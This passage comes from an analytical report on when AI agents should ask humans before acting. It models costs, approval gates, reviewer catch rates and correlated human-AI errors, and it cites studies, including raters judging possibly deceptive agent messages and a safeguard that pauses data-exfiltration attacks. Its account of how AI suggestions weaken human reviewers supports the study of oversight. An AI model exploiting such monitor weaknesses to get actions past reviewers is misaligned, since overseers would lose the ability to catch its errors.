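The agent should ask just before the deletion, the last point at which everything can still be undone. Asking at the start would be better only if the earlier steps took more than 400 units of work, or if the person knew nearly as much then as they would later. If their answers were equally reliable at both points, waiting would gain nothing and risk wasting the work done in the earlier steps.

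People usually know their own goals from the start, so questions about goals should come early. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, tested this by removing information from 84 tasks and supplying it at different points in more than 6,000 runs. On one set of short tasks, agents that never learned the missing goal had a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. This rose to 78% when they learned the goal a tenth of the way through, but only to 50% when they learned it three tenths of the way through. By seven tenths, learning it no longer helped. Information about which data to use stayed useful for longer, but supplying it nine tenths of the way through gave worse results than never supplying it.

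The decline was less steep in repairs to real software, where learning the goal 90% of the way through the task still gave 71% success, compared with 46% when the goal was never given. On a set of office tasks, the timing of goal information made no reliable difference. These experiments measure wasted work and failed tasks, not irreversible damage, so they are better evidence about asking early than about asking late. Gulati and colleagues also let three models from late 2025 decide when to ask. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On average, GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5 first asked at 50%, both of which are late for a question about goals.

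A long task may therefore need two questions, one about the goal at the start and one before the irreversible step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a dry run, in which the agent simulates its plan and shows the user the expected changes before making any. The user then gets some of the information that would otherwise come later in the task, but only to the extent that the simulation is accurate.

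It can be hard to tell which step is irreversible, because steps can be reversible separately but not together. If a company has two copies of a file, deleting either one is reversible while the other exists. An agent that judges each deletion by what existed when the task began may delete both without asking.

Once an agent has read data, Waghmare and Sufi's software treats any action that could send data outside as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. In recorded runs, it would have paused the harmful action in all 29 attacks that the researchers could trace, compared with 18 for a rule requiring approval before every change. It caught the other 11 only because it treats web requests as a possible way for data to leak. It produced 1,904 approval requests in 1,209 ordinary runs, about as many as the simpler rule's 1,895, so it didn't reduce the burden on users.

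### Acting first and reporting afterwards

For restorable actions, Waghmare and Sufi suggest that the agent act and then notify the user. A notification can be less disruptive than a question because work continues while the person reads it. It can also raise v by giving someone a reason to look for mistakes.

Let r be the cost of reading a report. Suppose the reviewer is as accurate afterwards as beforehand, reads every report in time and can always undo the action. Both arrangements then let the same errors through. Reporting saves c − r on every action but adds the cost of undoing whenever the reviewer objects, so it is better than asking when

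c − r > u[(1 − e)f + ed].

The expression in brackets is the chance of an objection, which is 0.0875 with the good reviewer and an error probability of 0.05. If undoing an action costs 5, objections add an average cost of about 0.44 per action. If reading a report costs 0.3 and answering a question costs 1, reporting saves 0.7 per action before objections and about 0.26 after them.

That small advantage disappears quickly if reports go unread. With a benefit of 10 and L = 100, reporting beats asking only if the reviewer reads about 92% of the reports in time. At L = 500, the reviewer has to read about 99%. Reporting therefore suits frequent actions with modest stakes, but the agent may still need to ask before taking a reversible action with high stakes.

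Anthropic's coding agent already works partly this way. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can edit files inside a project without a check because users can review the edits through version control, which keeps earlier versions. The same system is designed to block an agent that takes a vague request to "clean up old branches" as permission to delete branches from a shared server.

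Users also move towards supervising after the fact as they gain experience. Anthropic found that newcomers to the coding agent let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. This suggests that they were still watching, but v depends on how many of the agent's mistakes they caught in time, and interruption counts don't include the mistakes they missed.

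## When does asking stop paying because the human is barely better than the agent?

A question before an action and a report after it both rely on a person who can tell right actions from wrong ones. As agents improve, that person's edge over the agent shrinks, and eventually it is too small to justify a question. Under the basic rule, asking pays only when

e − h > c/L.

If a mistake is L times as bad as a question, asking reduces the expected loss only when the human's advantage is greater than 1/L. The advantage is the agent's error probability minus the human's in the case at hand. It must exceed 10 percentage points at L = 10, but only 1 point at L = 100. Suppose the agent is right 90% of the time and the human 95%. Counting each question as a loss of 1, asking at L = 10 prevents an average loss of 0.5, which is less than the question adds. At L = 100, it prevents an average loss of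 5. The break-even point is L = 20.

When stakes are high, even a tiny advantage is valuable, but it is hard to detect. Suppose the person is right 95% of the time. If the agent is right 85% of the time, about 70 checked decisions from each would make the gap twice its standard error. If the agent is right 94% of the time, it takes about 4,200 from each, and few companies will have that many decisions with known outcomes. But misjudging an advantage this close to c/L does little harm. If L is 100 and the true advantage is zero, each unnecessary question wastes only its own cost.

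The person also has to be more accurate than the agent on the decisions where the agent would ask, and those may differ a lot from the average decision. Take the earlier agent with ninety easy decisions and ten hard ones. It is right 96.1% of the time overall, so a person who is right 90% of the time on both kinds looks worse. But the agent is right on only 70% of the hard decisions, where the person is 20 points ahead. At L = 100, each question about a hard decision saves a net 19 on average. A company that compared only the overall scores would stop asking the person about the decisions where they help most.

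Shaikh found the same effect in a simulation. A weak model was right 60% of the time and a stronger helper 90%, but together they reached 96% when the model handed over 40% of its cases. Shaikh warns against giving much weight to the 6-point gain over the helper alone, because the simulated helper was just as accurate on hard cases as on easy ones. People often struggle with the same cases as the agent, which would also shrink the 20 points in the example.

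### Treating the answer as evidence

Under the basic rule, the agent does whatever the person says. Suppose instead that it can weigh the person's answer against its own judgment. It must choose between two options, and both mistakes are equally bad. The agent has confidence p, at least 0.5, that the first option is right. The person is right with probability q, whether or not the agent is.

If the person also picks the first option, the agent has no reason to change its plan. If they pick the second, there are two ways this could have happened:

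- The second option is right and so is the person, with probability (1 − p)q.
- The first option is right and the person is wrong, with probability p(1 − q).

By Bayes' rule, the agent should switch only if the first probability is larger. Multiplying out gives q − pq > p − pq, which simplifies to q > p, so the person's accuracy must exceed the agent's confidence.

If q is no larger than p, the agent does what it would have done anyway and gains nothing. If q is larger, the agent ends up following the person every time, and its chance of being right goes from p to q. The gain in accuracy is therefore

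max(0, q − p).

For example, suppose the agent is 90% confident and the person is right 80% of the time. The chance that the agent is right and the person is wrong is 0.18, and the chance of the reverse is 0.08. If the person disagrees, the agent's confidence therefore falls to 69%, but it still prefers its first choice. If the person agrees, its confidence rises to 97%. Neither answer changes the agent's choice, so it is still right 90% of the time. An agent that started at 70% would switch when the person disagreed, which would raise its accuracy by 10 points.

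Because q − p equals e − h, weighing the answer instead of obeying it doesn't change when the agent should ask, but it does reduce the damage from asking someone less reliable than the agent. At L = 100, an agent that is 90% confident and asks the person who is right 80% of the time loses 11 if it obeys the answer. If it weighs the answer, it loses only 1, which is the loss from asking itself.

In Pathak and Krishna's robot experiments, the gain from asking was close to q − p, the human's accuracy minus the agent's. Without help, the four models with usable results did no better than always naming the most common cause of failure. After one question, they were right 70% to 81% of the time, close to the simulated human's 80%.

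Those answers, however, used the same words as the list of options. Pathak and Krishna then rephrased them the way a person might, as in "it kept sliding right out of the fingers". Two of the four models handled the rephrased answers well, but accuracy after asking fell from 77% to 48% for one of the others, Nvidia's Cosmos3-Nano. That model was right 31% to 39% of the time unaided, so its gain from asking shrank from about 38–46 points to 9–17. The experiment set a penalty of 3 for a question and 10 for a wrong repair, so asking was worthwhile only if it raised accuracy by more than 30 points. It no longer did, even though the person knew just as much as before. So q should measure how accurate the answer is after the agent has interpreted it.

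### When a less accurate person can still help

The max(0, q − p) result gives no value to asking a person who is less accurate than the agent, because it assumes that the two possible mistakes are equally bad and that the person provides only an answer, with no other information. Relaxing either assumption can make such a person worth asking.

Suppose an agent is 95% sure that a folder is junk. Deleting a folder somebody needs loses 100, while keeping a useless one loses 10. Without advice the agent should delete it, at an average loss of 5. Suppose it first asks a person who is right 90% of the time. If they say the folder is needed, the chance that it is needed rises from 5% to 32%. The agent should then keep it, because deleting it would lose 32 on average and keeping it about 7. Following this person's answers cuts the average loss from 5 to 1.45, so asking is worth 3.55, before subtracting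 any loss from asking itself, even though the person is less accurate than the agent. If both mistakes lost the same amount, asking would be worth nothing, because the agent should delete the folder whatever the person said.

In general, an objection should stop the agent when

eqL > (1 − e)(1 − q)K,

where K is the loss from wrongly holding back. In the folder example, someone who is right two thirds of the time just passes this test. Their answer would be worth only 0.17, though, so it wouldn't cover the cost of a question.

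Having more than two options can also make asking worthwhile, because a wrong answer is then less likely to match the agent's second choice. For example, an agent might be diagnosing a fault with ten possible causes. It gives one cause a 50% chance, another 40%, and splits the last 10% evenly among the rest. It asks a technician who is right only 36% of the time and whose wrong answers are spread evenly over the other nine causes. If the technician names the agent's second choice, that is strong evidence for it, because a technician who was wrong would name it only about 7% of the time. The agent should then switch to it, and otherwise keep its first choice. This makes the agent right 61% of the time, better than either of them alone. If the agent had instead split its remaining 50% evenly among the other nine causes, the technician would have had to be right more than half the time for the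 answer to change the agent's choice.

A person can also say how sure they are. Suppose someone feels sure half the time, and is right 95% of the time when sure and 65% when unsure, or 80% overall. An agent that is 90% confident should follow the sure answers and ignore the others, which makes it right 92.5% of the time. That gain of 2.5 points is worth a question at L = 100 but not at L = 10.

Real people's confidence may separate their right answers from their wrong ones less well than in the example above. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, had 416 paid raters, in committees of three, judge material such as agents' plans and possibly deceptive AI outputs. A confidence signal can be scored by picking one right and one wrong answer at random and seeing how often the right one had the higher confidence, counting ties as half, so a useless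 signal scores 50%. Agreement within the human committees, used as a measure of their confidence, scored 64%, compared with 73% for the confidence stated by Claude Sonnet and 68% for Google's Gemini. The person in the example would score 73%, so these committees would have helped the agent less.

### The reviewer at an approval gate

The folder example works like the approval gate described earlier, where asking beats acting when

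edL − (1 − e)fB > c,

and the asking threshold is

e* = (c + fB) / (dL + fB).

In the folder example, the catch rate d is 0.9, the false rejection rate f is 0.1 and the benefit B is 10, so the left side of the inequality is 4.5 − 0.95, or 3.55 again. If B equals L and the reviewer is equally accurate on right and wrong actions, the left side becomes (q − p)L, so the two-option result is a special case of the gate formula.

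The threshold is c/(dL) for a reviewer who never rejects a right action. The table shows this threshold for c = 1 and L = 1,000, along with two cases in which the reviewer rejects 3% of right actions.

| Catch rate (d) | e* with f = 0 | e* with f = 0.03, B = 10 | e* with f = 0.03, B = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0011 | 0.0014 | 0.0044 |
| 0.136 | 0.0074 | 0.0095 | 0.029 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.026 | 0.075 |

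The middle row uses the catch rate of the paid testers who reviewed a coding agent's permission prompts. Lowering the catch rate from 0.9 to 0.136 makes the threshold nearly seven times as high, and a catch rate of 0.05 makes it 18 times as high. False rejections lose more when the action is more valuable. With B at 100, the expected loss from a 3% false rejection rate is three times the loss from asking the question.

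These thresholds apply when the agent can only ask or act. If it can also refrain from acting and B is 10, a reviewer with a catch rate of 0.05 is again never worth asking.

Including the option to refrain also exposes a reviewer who adds no information at all. Suppose they reject 10% of proposals at random, so that d and f are both 0.1. With B = 10 and L = 1,000, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.02. At e = 0.05, acting is worth −40.5 and asking −37.45, so this reviewer seems to be worth 3 questions. But the improvement comes entirely from blocking some of a set of actions that weren't worth taking. In general, asking a random reviewer is worth

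(1 − r) × (the value of acting) − c,

where r is the share they reject. If acting is worthwhile, this is less than acting. If it isn't, refraining is better. So there are no stakes at which the agent should ask.

By Bayes' rule, a rejection multiplies the odds that an action is wrong by d/f, the reviewer's catch rate divided by their false rejection rate. This ratio is 1 for the random reviewer and 16 for the good reviewer from earlier (d = 0.8, f = 0.05). If an action has a 5% chance of being wrong, the good reviewer's rejection raises that chance to 46% and their approval lowers it to 1.1%. For a reviewer with d = 0.136 and f = 0.03, a rejection still raises it to 19%, but an approval lowers it only to 4.5%, so an agent that treated the approval as proof of safety would be badly overconfident.

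People can do much better when judging safety is their whole task. Shi and colleagues' committees correctly judged 89.7% of detailed unsafe agent plans. Their accuracy was lower when an AI offered them three candidate answers (81.2%) or divided up the task and filled in parts of it (84.9%). Both forms of help came with higher accuracy on safe plans, so the committees probably made fewer false rejections. If we ignore false rejections and set L to 1,000, a fall from 89.7% to 81.2% raises the asking threshold only from 0.0011 to 0.0012, but the share of unsafe plans that are missed rises from 10.3% to 18.8%. Asking can therefore be the correct decision with or without the AI's candidate answers, even though nearly twice as many accidents remain when the committee uses them.

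### Facts and wishes

The questions so far have been questions of fact, which either the human or the agent could in principle answer better. For example, whether any program still reads a folder doesn't depend on what the user thinks, and an agent that can search every program may know better than the user. Pathak and Krishna trained a simple classifier on their robot's force readings, and in 98.6% of cases it correctly identified why the robot had dropped an object. A robot with that classifier would have no reason to consult the simulated human, who was right 80% of the time, however expensive the repair.

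When an agent asks about the user's own wishes, such as whether they would rather have a cheap flight or a short one, the user's answer is right almost by definition. Users can still misread the question, overlook consequences or change their minds, and an employee may be answering for a company whose wishes they only partly know. But h, the chance that the answer is wrong, is usually small, and an agent can get better at predicting the answer without becoming a better authority on it than the user.

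The effect of higher stakes therefore depends on whether the question is about a fact or a wish. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of being wrong. If the question is about a fact and the person is wrong 5% of the time, the agent should never ask under the basic rule. If it is about a wish and the person's answer is wrong 0.5% of the time, asking is worthwhile once L exceeds about 67. High enough stakes nearly always justify asking about a wish, unless the agent is as certain of the answer as the person is.

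Permission, like wishes, has to come from the human. A manager asked to approve a payment may know less than the agent about whether the invoice is genuine, but only the manager can decide whether to spend the money. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject its plans far more often than its permission prompts, perhaps partly because a plan gives them a chance to say that they wanted something else, while a prompt to run a command is mostly about whether the command is safe.

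Many questions mix the two. "Should I delete these exports?" depends on whether anyone still uses them and on whether the user minds losing them. Suppose the agent is right about the first 98% of the time and can guess the second 80% of the time, while the user's figures are 85% and 99%. If the decision is right only when both parts are, and errors in the two parts are independent, then:

| Who settles what | Chance that both parts are right |
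|---|---|
| The agent settles both | 78.4% |
| The user settles both | 84.2% |
| The agent settles the fact and the user the wish | 97.0% |

Asking the user the whole question gains about 6 points, which is worthwhile only when L is above 17. Asking only what the user wants gains nearly 19 points and is worthwhile from about L = 5. The agent should therefore find out who uses the exports, tell the user, and ask whether they want to keep them. A user may seem to add almost nothing because the agent is asking them about the wrong part of the question.

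### How people and AI systems compare

Recent comparisons of human and AI accuracy mostly concern facts, because researchers need an answer key. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, which simulates a panel of doctors. According to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026), the researchers turned 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 emergency department records into interactive exercises. The system and generalist physicians began each case with little information and could ask questions or order tests. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier report on the project, a language model called the Gatekeeper released findings from the case file on request, and a second model graded the final diagnoses.

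The table sets these results beside the overall scores from Shi and colleagues.

| Task | Human accuracy | AI accuracy | Human advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult journal cases | 36.1% | 83.2% | −47.1 points |
| Emergency department cases | 46.8% | 80.3% | −33.5 points |
| Judgments for overseeing AI | 62.5% | 65.3% | −2.8 points |

On these averages, the basic rule implies that MAI-DxO should not ask one of the physicians for a diagnosis, however high the stakes. By the same rule, the physicians should consult the system on the journal cases whenever doing so costs less than 47% of the stakes. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) similarly recommends using models like OpenAI's o1 for second opinions until they have been tested in trials with patients. That older model outperformed physicians in a separate *Science* study that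 included real emergency cases.

The Microsoft figures don't transfer directly to a hospital, because the physicians were generalists working alone. A hospital would send many of these cases to specialists, whose h could be far lower. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study included no specialist teams and didn't measure what happened to patients. It also reports that physicians scored 22% on the journal cases without textbooks and online references, 14 points less than with them, so h depends on what the person can look up as well as what they know.

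Average accuracy also doesn't show whether a physician would help on the cases where the system is unsure. The technician in the ten-cause example was right only 36% of the time, about the same as these physicians, and still improved the agent's diagnosis. To benefit from such answers, the agent needs reasonable probabilities for the alternative diagnoses, and current models may be weak at this. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study by Arya Rao and colleagues at Harvard, which found that models were good at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing the diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms. A model that overlooks the second most likely disease will have trouble judging whether a doctor's answer could change its diagnosis.

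Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that will compare the system's assessments of patients with physicians' independent evaluations. If the researchers report the results case by case, they could show how often the physician is right when the system is wrong.

Shi and colleagues already have such data for 3,957 questions in eight datasets. The committees were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of them, and the reverse on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which to believe would be right 78.0% of the time, nearly 13 points more than Sonnet alone. At L = 100, that gain would be worth almost 13 questions per decision, or about 4 for each committee member.

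The researchers couldn't capture much of this gain. They tested rules that used confidence scores to choose between the human's answer and the AI's, across 260 combinations of dataset, signal and pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better source alone. So a negative average advantage is a reasonable argument against asking in practice, even though the person could have corrected many of the AI's mistakes.

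The study's design partly explains the near-tie between people and AI. The study kept only datasets on which the AI models used for screening scored below 70%, which excluded tasks that AI already does well. The raters were crowd workers, and experts might have done better. The study also accepted datasets in which up to 10% of the answer labels might be wrong, so the 2.8-point gap is weak evidence about who is more accurate. This matters at L = 100, where a gap of that size makes asking worthwhile only if people are the more accurate ones.

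Results also varied widely between tasks. People corrected the AI relatively often on questions about deceptive behavior, but on questions about bias and fairness they were much more often wrong where the AI was right. Accuracy also depended on how the AI presented a question. Committees that saw three candidate answers were more than 30 points more accurate than unaided ones on the bias questions, but 26 points less accurate on one set of factual questions. An agent that estimates h from one kind of question, or one way of asking it, could easily be off by more than the human advantage needed to justify asking.

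## What if the human and the agent make the same mistakes?

An agent and a person who are each right 90% of the time may be wrong in quite different cases or in exactly the same ones, and we can't tell which from their average accuracy. Whether asking helps depends on how accurate the person is in the cases where the agent asks.

The agent described earlier asks only about its ten hard decisions in a hundred, where its error probability is 0.30. A person who was wrong on 10% of both easy and hard decisions was well worth asking. If the person is instead wrong on about 7% of the easy decisions and 40% of the hard ones, the average is still 10%. But at L = 100, asking about a hard decision now loses 41 on average, while acting alone loses 30, so the agent should no longer ask.

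Models of human–AI teams often assume that a person's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) defends this assumption for easy cases, where human mistakes tend to be rare and random. But an agent that follows the asking rule handles the easy cases alone and asks about the ones it is unsure of, where the assumption is least likely to hold.

### How correlation weakens a veto

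The error correlation, ρ, is 0 if the person and the agent go wrong independently and 1 if they are always wrong together. The probability that both are wrong in the same case is

eh + ρ√(e(1−e)h(1−h)).

The first term is the probability that both are wrong if their errors are independent, and the second is the amount that correlation adds. If the person and the agent are each wrong 10% of the time, the square root is 0.09. With independent errors, both are wrong in 1% of cases, so the person catches 90% of the agent's mistakes. With ρ = 0.5, both are wrong in 5.5% of cases, so the person misses 55% of the agent's mistakes and the catch rate d is 0.45. The person's other errors, in 4.5% of cases, are rejections of correct actions. Since 90% of the agent's actions are correct, the false rejection rate f is 0.05.

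The table applies the approval gate formula, edL − (1 − e)fB, with L = 60 and B = 10.

| Error correlation (ρ) | Both wrong | Catch rate (d) | False rejection rate (f) | Value of the veto before costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 4.5 |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 0.68 | 0.075 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.45 | 0.05 | 2.25 |
| 0.75 | 7.8% | 0.23 | 0.025 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When e and h are equal, the formula simplifies to (1 − ρ)e(1 − e)(L − B), so a correlation of 0.5 halves the value of the veto regardless of the stakes. In this example, a question that costs 1 is no longer worth asking once ρ exceeds about 0.78. If the same catch and false rejection rates applied to every proposal, increasing ρ from 0 to 0.5 would raise the asking threshold from 0.036 to 0.055.

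The correlation ρ no longer affects the average gain in accuracy if the person's answer always replaces the agent's and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The person corrects the agent in some cases and overrules a right decision in others. Shared mistakes reduce both counts equally, so the average gain stays at e − h. With both error rates at 10%, replacing the agent's answer gains nothing. The veto still gains something because stopping a wrong action saves 60, while stopping a right one loses only 10.

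That cancellation holds for a fixed set of cases. When the agent chooses which cases to ask about, correlation can raise h in those cases. In the example with ten hard decisions, the error correlation over all hundred decisions is only about 0.15, but that is enough to make asking a mistake every time.

Correlated errors also make agreement less reassuring. In the earlier example, an agent that was 90% confident became 97% confident when a person who is right 80% of the time agreed with it. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, agreement raises the agent's confidence only to 91%, and disagreement lowers it to 86% instead of 69%.

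A reviewer can be useless even when the correlation ρ between their errors and the agent's is modest. If the agent is wrong 5% of the time and the person 20%, ρ can't exceed about 0.46, and at that value the person misses all of the agent's errors. A company that can directly measure the share of the agent's errors that the reviewer catches should therefore use that instead of ρ.

### How correlated are human and AI errors?

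Direct estimates are scarce, but two studies from 2026 provide them. Shi and colleagues compared their committees of paid raters with AI models on questions about AI safety. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, asked 136 members of the public and four models to tell real photographs from AI-generated imitations. The photographs were of the kind people submit in civil disputes, such as pictures of damaged goods.

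| Study | Correlation between human and model | Correlation between two models |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Tan and colleagues | 0.26 to 0.34 | 0.66 to 0.84 |

If a person and an agent are each wrong 10% of the time, correlations of 0.26 to 0.41 between their errors would give catch rates of about 0.67 to 0.53, instead of the 0.9 expected if their errors were independent. These figures are only a rough guide, because error rates in both studies were much higher than 10%. Tan and colleagues also had few human ratings of each image, and careless slips by individuals would make the correlation lower than it would be for a committee.

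As mentioned earlier, Shi and colleagues' committees were right and Claude Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of questions. If the committees' errors and Claude Sonnet's had been independent, that figure would have been about 22%.

Even so, people made better partners for Sonnet than a second model did. On seven of the eight datasets, the committees corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Google's Gemini did, although Gemini was more accurate overall. For example, on reports by a simulated trading agent, the committees correctly judged 31 honest messages that Sonnet had called deceptive, and the reverse happened twice.

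A weak correlation doesn't guarantee that people will help where the model fails. The hardest imitations in Tan and colleagues' study came from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. The models detected 5.9% of them on average and people detected 48.5%, but people also called 35.8% of the real photographs fake. A person calling a picture fake therefore raised the odds that it was one of these imitations by a factor of only about 1.4.

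### Where shared mistakes come from

Some cases are hard for both the human and the agent. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on doctors who use language models, gives the example of breast cancer screening, where lesions that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI. It proposes a paired-error audit, which checks the clinician and the model against known answers on the same cases and counts how often both fail. If both often fail, the agent needs a specialist or a further test, since more time from the same reviewer may not be enough. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the slowest fifth of answers took about two minutes each and were right 61% of the time, compared with 72% for the fastest fifth, probably because the harder pictures took longer to answer.

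When an agent is unsure of an answer, the person it asks won't necessarily do better. Shi and colleagues looked at questions on which at most three of Sonnet's five sampled answers agreed. On questions about cultural knowledge, the committees were right and Sonnet wrong 33 times, and the reverse happened 17 times. On reasoning puzzles, the committees were right in 11 such disagreements and Sonnet in 17.

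The human and the agent can also make the same mistake because they have the same information. A coding agent and its reviewer may both rely on an old note that says a folder is unused. The reviewer should then look at something the agent hasn't seen, such as an access log, or ask the folder's owner.

Asking a second AI model is a poor substitute for new evidence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, especially among more accurate models and models from the same developer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. All four of Tan and colleagues' models missed the same 38.8% of the fake photographs. Four detectors with the same average skill but independent errors would all have missed only about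 10%. A reviewer who pastes the agent's question into another chatbot may therefore get the same wrong answer and pass it back to the agent.

The third source of shared mistakes is the way the agent asks its question. A reviewer who sees the agent's proposal before forming a view may lean towards it, whether or not it is right. The agent can reduce this effect by asking for the reviewer's judgment first, or by showing the evidence without its own conclusion.

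### What happens when people see the AI's answer first

Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgments. Some raters worked unaided. Others saw three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, with short reasons. A third group worked through subtasks that Gemini had set out, and Gemini had filled in the answers where its confidence was high.

| Committee | Right overall | Right when the model was wrong | Right when the model was right |
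|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | 76% |
| Shown Sonnet's candidate answers | 61.7% | 20.6% | 84% |
| Unaided, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | 78% |
| Given Gemini's subtasks | 64.5% | 21.8% | 89% |

Gemini's help raised overall accuracy by two points, but the committees corrected far fewer of its errors. A company that tracked only overall accuracy would think its reviewers had improved.

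At an approval gate, asking can be the best choice at some level of stakes only if (1 − e)B(d − f) exceeds c. If each of these judgments were a simple approval or rejection, asking an unaided committee about Sonnet's proposals could be worthwhile only if the benefit of a right action were at least 12 times the burden of a question. If the committee saw Sonnet's candidate answers, that minimum would rise to about 37 times. For Gemini, it would rise from 11 to 14 times.

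The candidate answers were meant to help raters notice when Sonnet's favorite was wrong, but they seldom did. When the favorite was wrong and the list included a right answer, raters who picked from the list chose the right answer 11% of the time on questions about deception and 16% on questions about which of two replies a user preferred. On the cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96% of its subtasks and left raters no blanks in 86.5% of sessions.

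In one example, a trading agent told its manager that it had received insider tips but hadn't acted on them directly. The answer key labels the message honest because it disclosed the tips, and all three unaided raters agreed. All three raters who saw Sonnet's candidates called it deceptive, but they were less confident on average than the unaided raters.

Shi and colleagues recruited each group separately instead of assigning people at random, so differences between the people may account for part of the gap. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment with 2,784 people who extracted emissions data from company reports, found that attitudes towards AI predicted success in working with its suggestions better than demographic factors did. Still, Shi and colleagues saw the same pattern with both models and both kinds of help.

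Asking for the person's judgment first also has a drawback. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) notes that although a private first answer can preserve information the AI lacks, early advice can supply knowledge the person lacks. Shi and colleagues suggest testing both asking first and showing the person evidence without a verdict. A coding agent could show the access log and ask "Does anyone still need this folder?" before revealing that it wants to delete the folder. This probably takes longer than approving a deletion, so it makes sense mainly when the stakes justify a higher c.

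Combining the answers afterwards recovered little of what the committees could have added, because the rules couldn't reliably select the correct source. For example, one rule sent 83 more questions to humans than a simpler rule did. Those extra referrals corrected 17 of Sonnet's errors but introduced 16 new ones.

Confident errors are especially hard to correct. In 39 cases where a household robot should have refused an unsafe request, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, while the committees answered correctly. The rule compared how consistent each side's answers were and favored the AI in a tie, so it kept all 39 errors. An agent that asked a human only when its own answers varied would not have asked about any of these cases.

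### Counting the same evidence twice

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who receives advice from an AI that knows some of the same things. Each estimates an unknown number from a set of clues, and the loss is the squared error. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

The marginal value of the AI's advice is how much it would reduce the person's loss if they used it perfectly. This can be much larger or smaller than the value of the AI's answer alone. Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise false alarms for 1% of healthy people. After one alarm, the chance of disease is 6.5%. After two, it is 83% if the errors are independent, but still 6.5% if the AI merely repeats the doctor's reading of the same scan.

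People may not notice the repetition. Correlation neglect means treating two sources as independent when they share evidence, so that the shared part counts twice. Amin and colleagues measure the strength of each source by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H the human's and τ_A the AI's, and let T be their sum. The expected loss of a person who neglects correlation is

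1/T + 2λτ_A/T².

The first term is what the loss would be if the sources were independent, and the second is the extra loss from their overlap. The table shows expected losses when τ₀ and τ_H are both 1 and the person has 60% of the AI's clues.

| AI's precision | Human alone | AI alone | Human who double-counts | Human who allows for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
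| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

In the top row, the weak AI makes a person who double-counts slightly worse, which Amin and colleagues call impairment. In the middle row, the person and the AI do better together than either does alone, which is complementarity. In the bottom row, the AI does better without the person, so automation is best. Impairment changes to complementarity at a precision of 0.4, and complementarity changes to automation at about 1.21. A person who allowed for the overlap would improve on the AI in every row, so automation is best only because the person double-counts.

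The overlap between the human's and the AI's mistakes determines which of these stages occur. Below 50% overlap, even a weak AI helps. Above 75% in this example, combining the two no longer beats using the better one alone, and the best choice switches directly from the human alone to the AI alone.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to yes-or-no decisions and adds trust, a number that multiplies the weight a person gives the AI's evidence. Distrust can protect someone who double-counts. A weak AI can do harm once the overlap exceeds 50% if the person trusts it fully, or 75% at half trust. But a distrustful person also gains less from a strong AI, so automation becomes best sooner.

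The estimates of trust and overlap come from ChatBench, an experiment in which people answered test questions, saw an AI's response and then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. Trust was only 0.285, about a quarter of the ideal weight. The overlap was 7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 13% for Meta's smaller Llama-3.1-8b. At that level of trust, a weak AI would do harm only if the overlap exceeded about 86%, so double-counting wasn't a serious problem here. GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time, compared with 85.1% for the people it helped. Llama alone was about as accurate as the people it helped.

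ChatBench participants relied on the AI too little, while Shi and colleagues' raters followed the models' mistakes. The order of answering may partly explain the difference, since ChatBench participants recorded their own answers before consulting the AI. GPT-4o was also far more accurate than the people it advised, whereas Shi and colleagues' models were about as accurate as the raters. Neither study varied the order while keeping everything else the same.

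### When the human advises the agent

Both models describe an AI that advises a human, who then decides. An approval gate works this way too, because the agent's proposal is advice to the reviewer. A reviewer who has read the same outdated note as the agent may mistake the proposal for independent confirmation and approve it with too much confidence.

When the agent asks a question and then decides for itself, the roles are reversed. The human's answer is still worth only what it adds to the agent's knowledge, but overlap must now be measured as the share of the *human's* clues that the agent already has. Suppose each has 100 clues and they share 20. If the agent expands to 400 clues from the same sources, it will share about 80 with the human. The human still has 20% of the agent's clues, which is why Amin and colleagues treat overlap as stable while AI improves. But the agent now has 80%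 of the human's clues, up from 20%.

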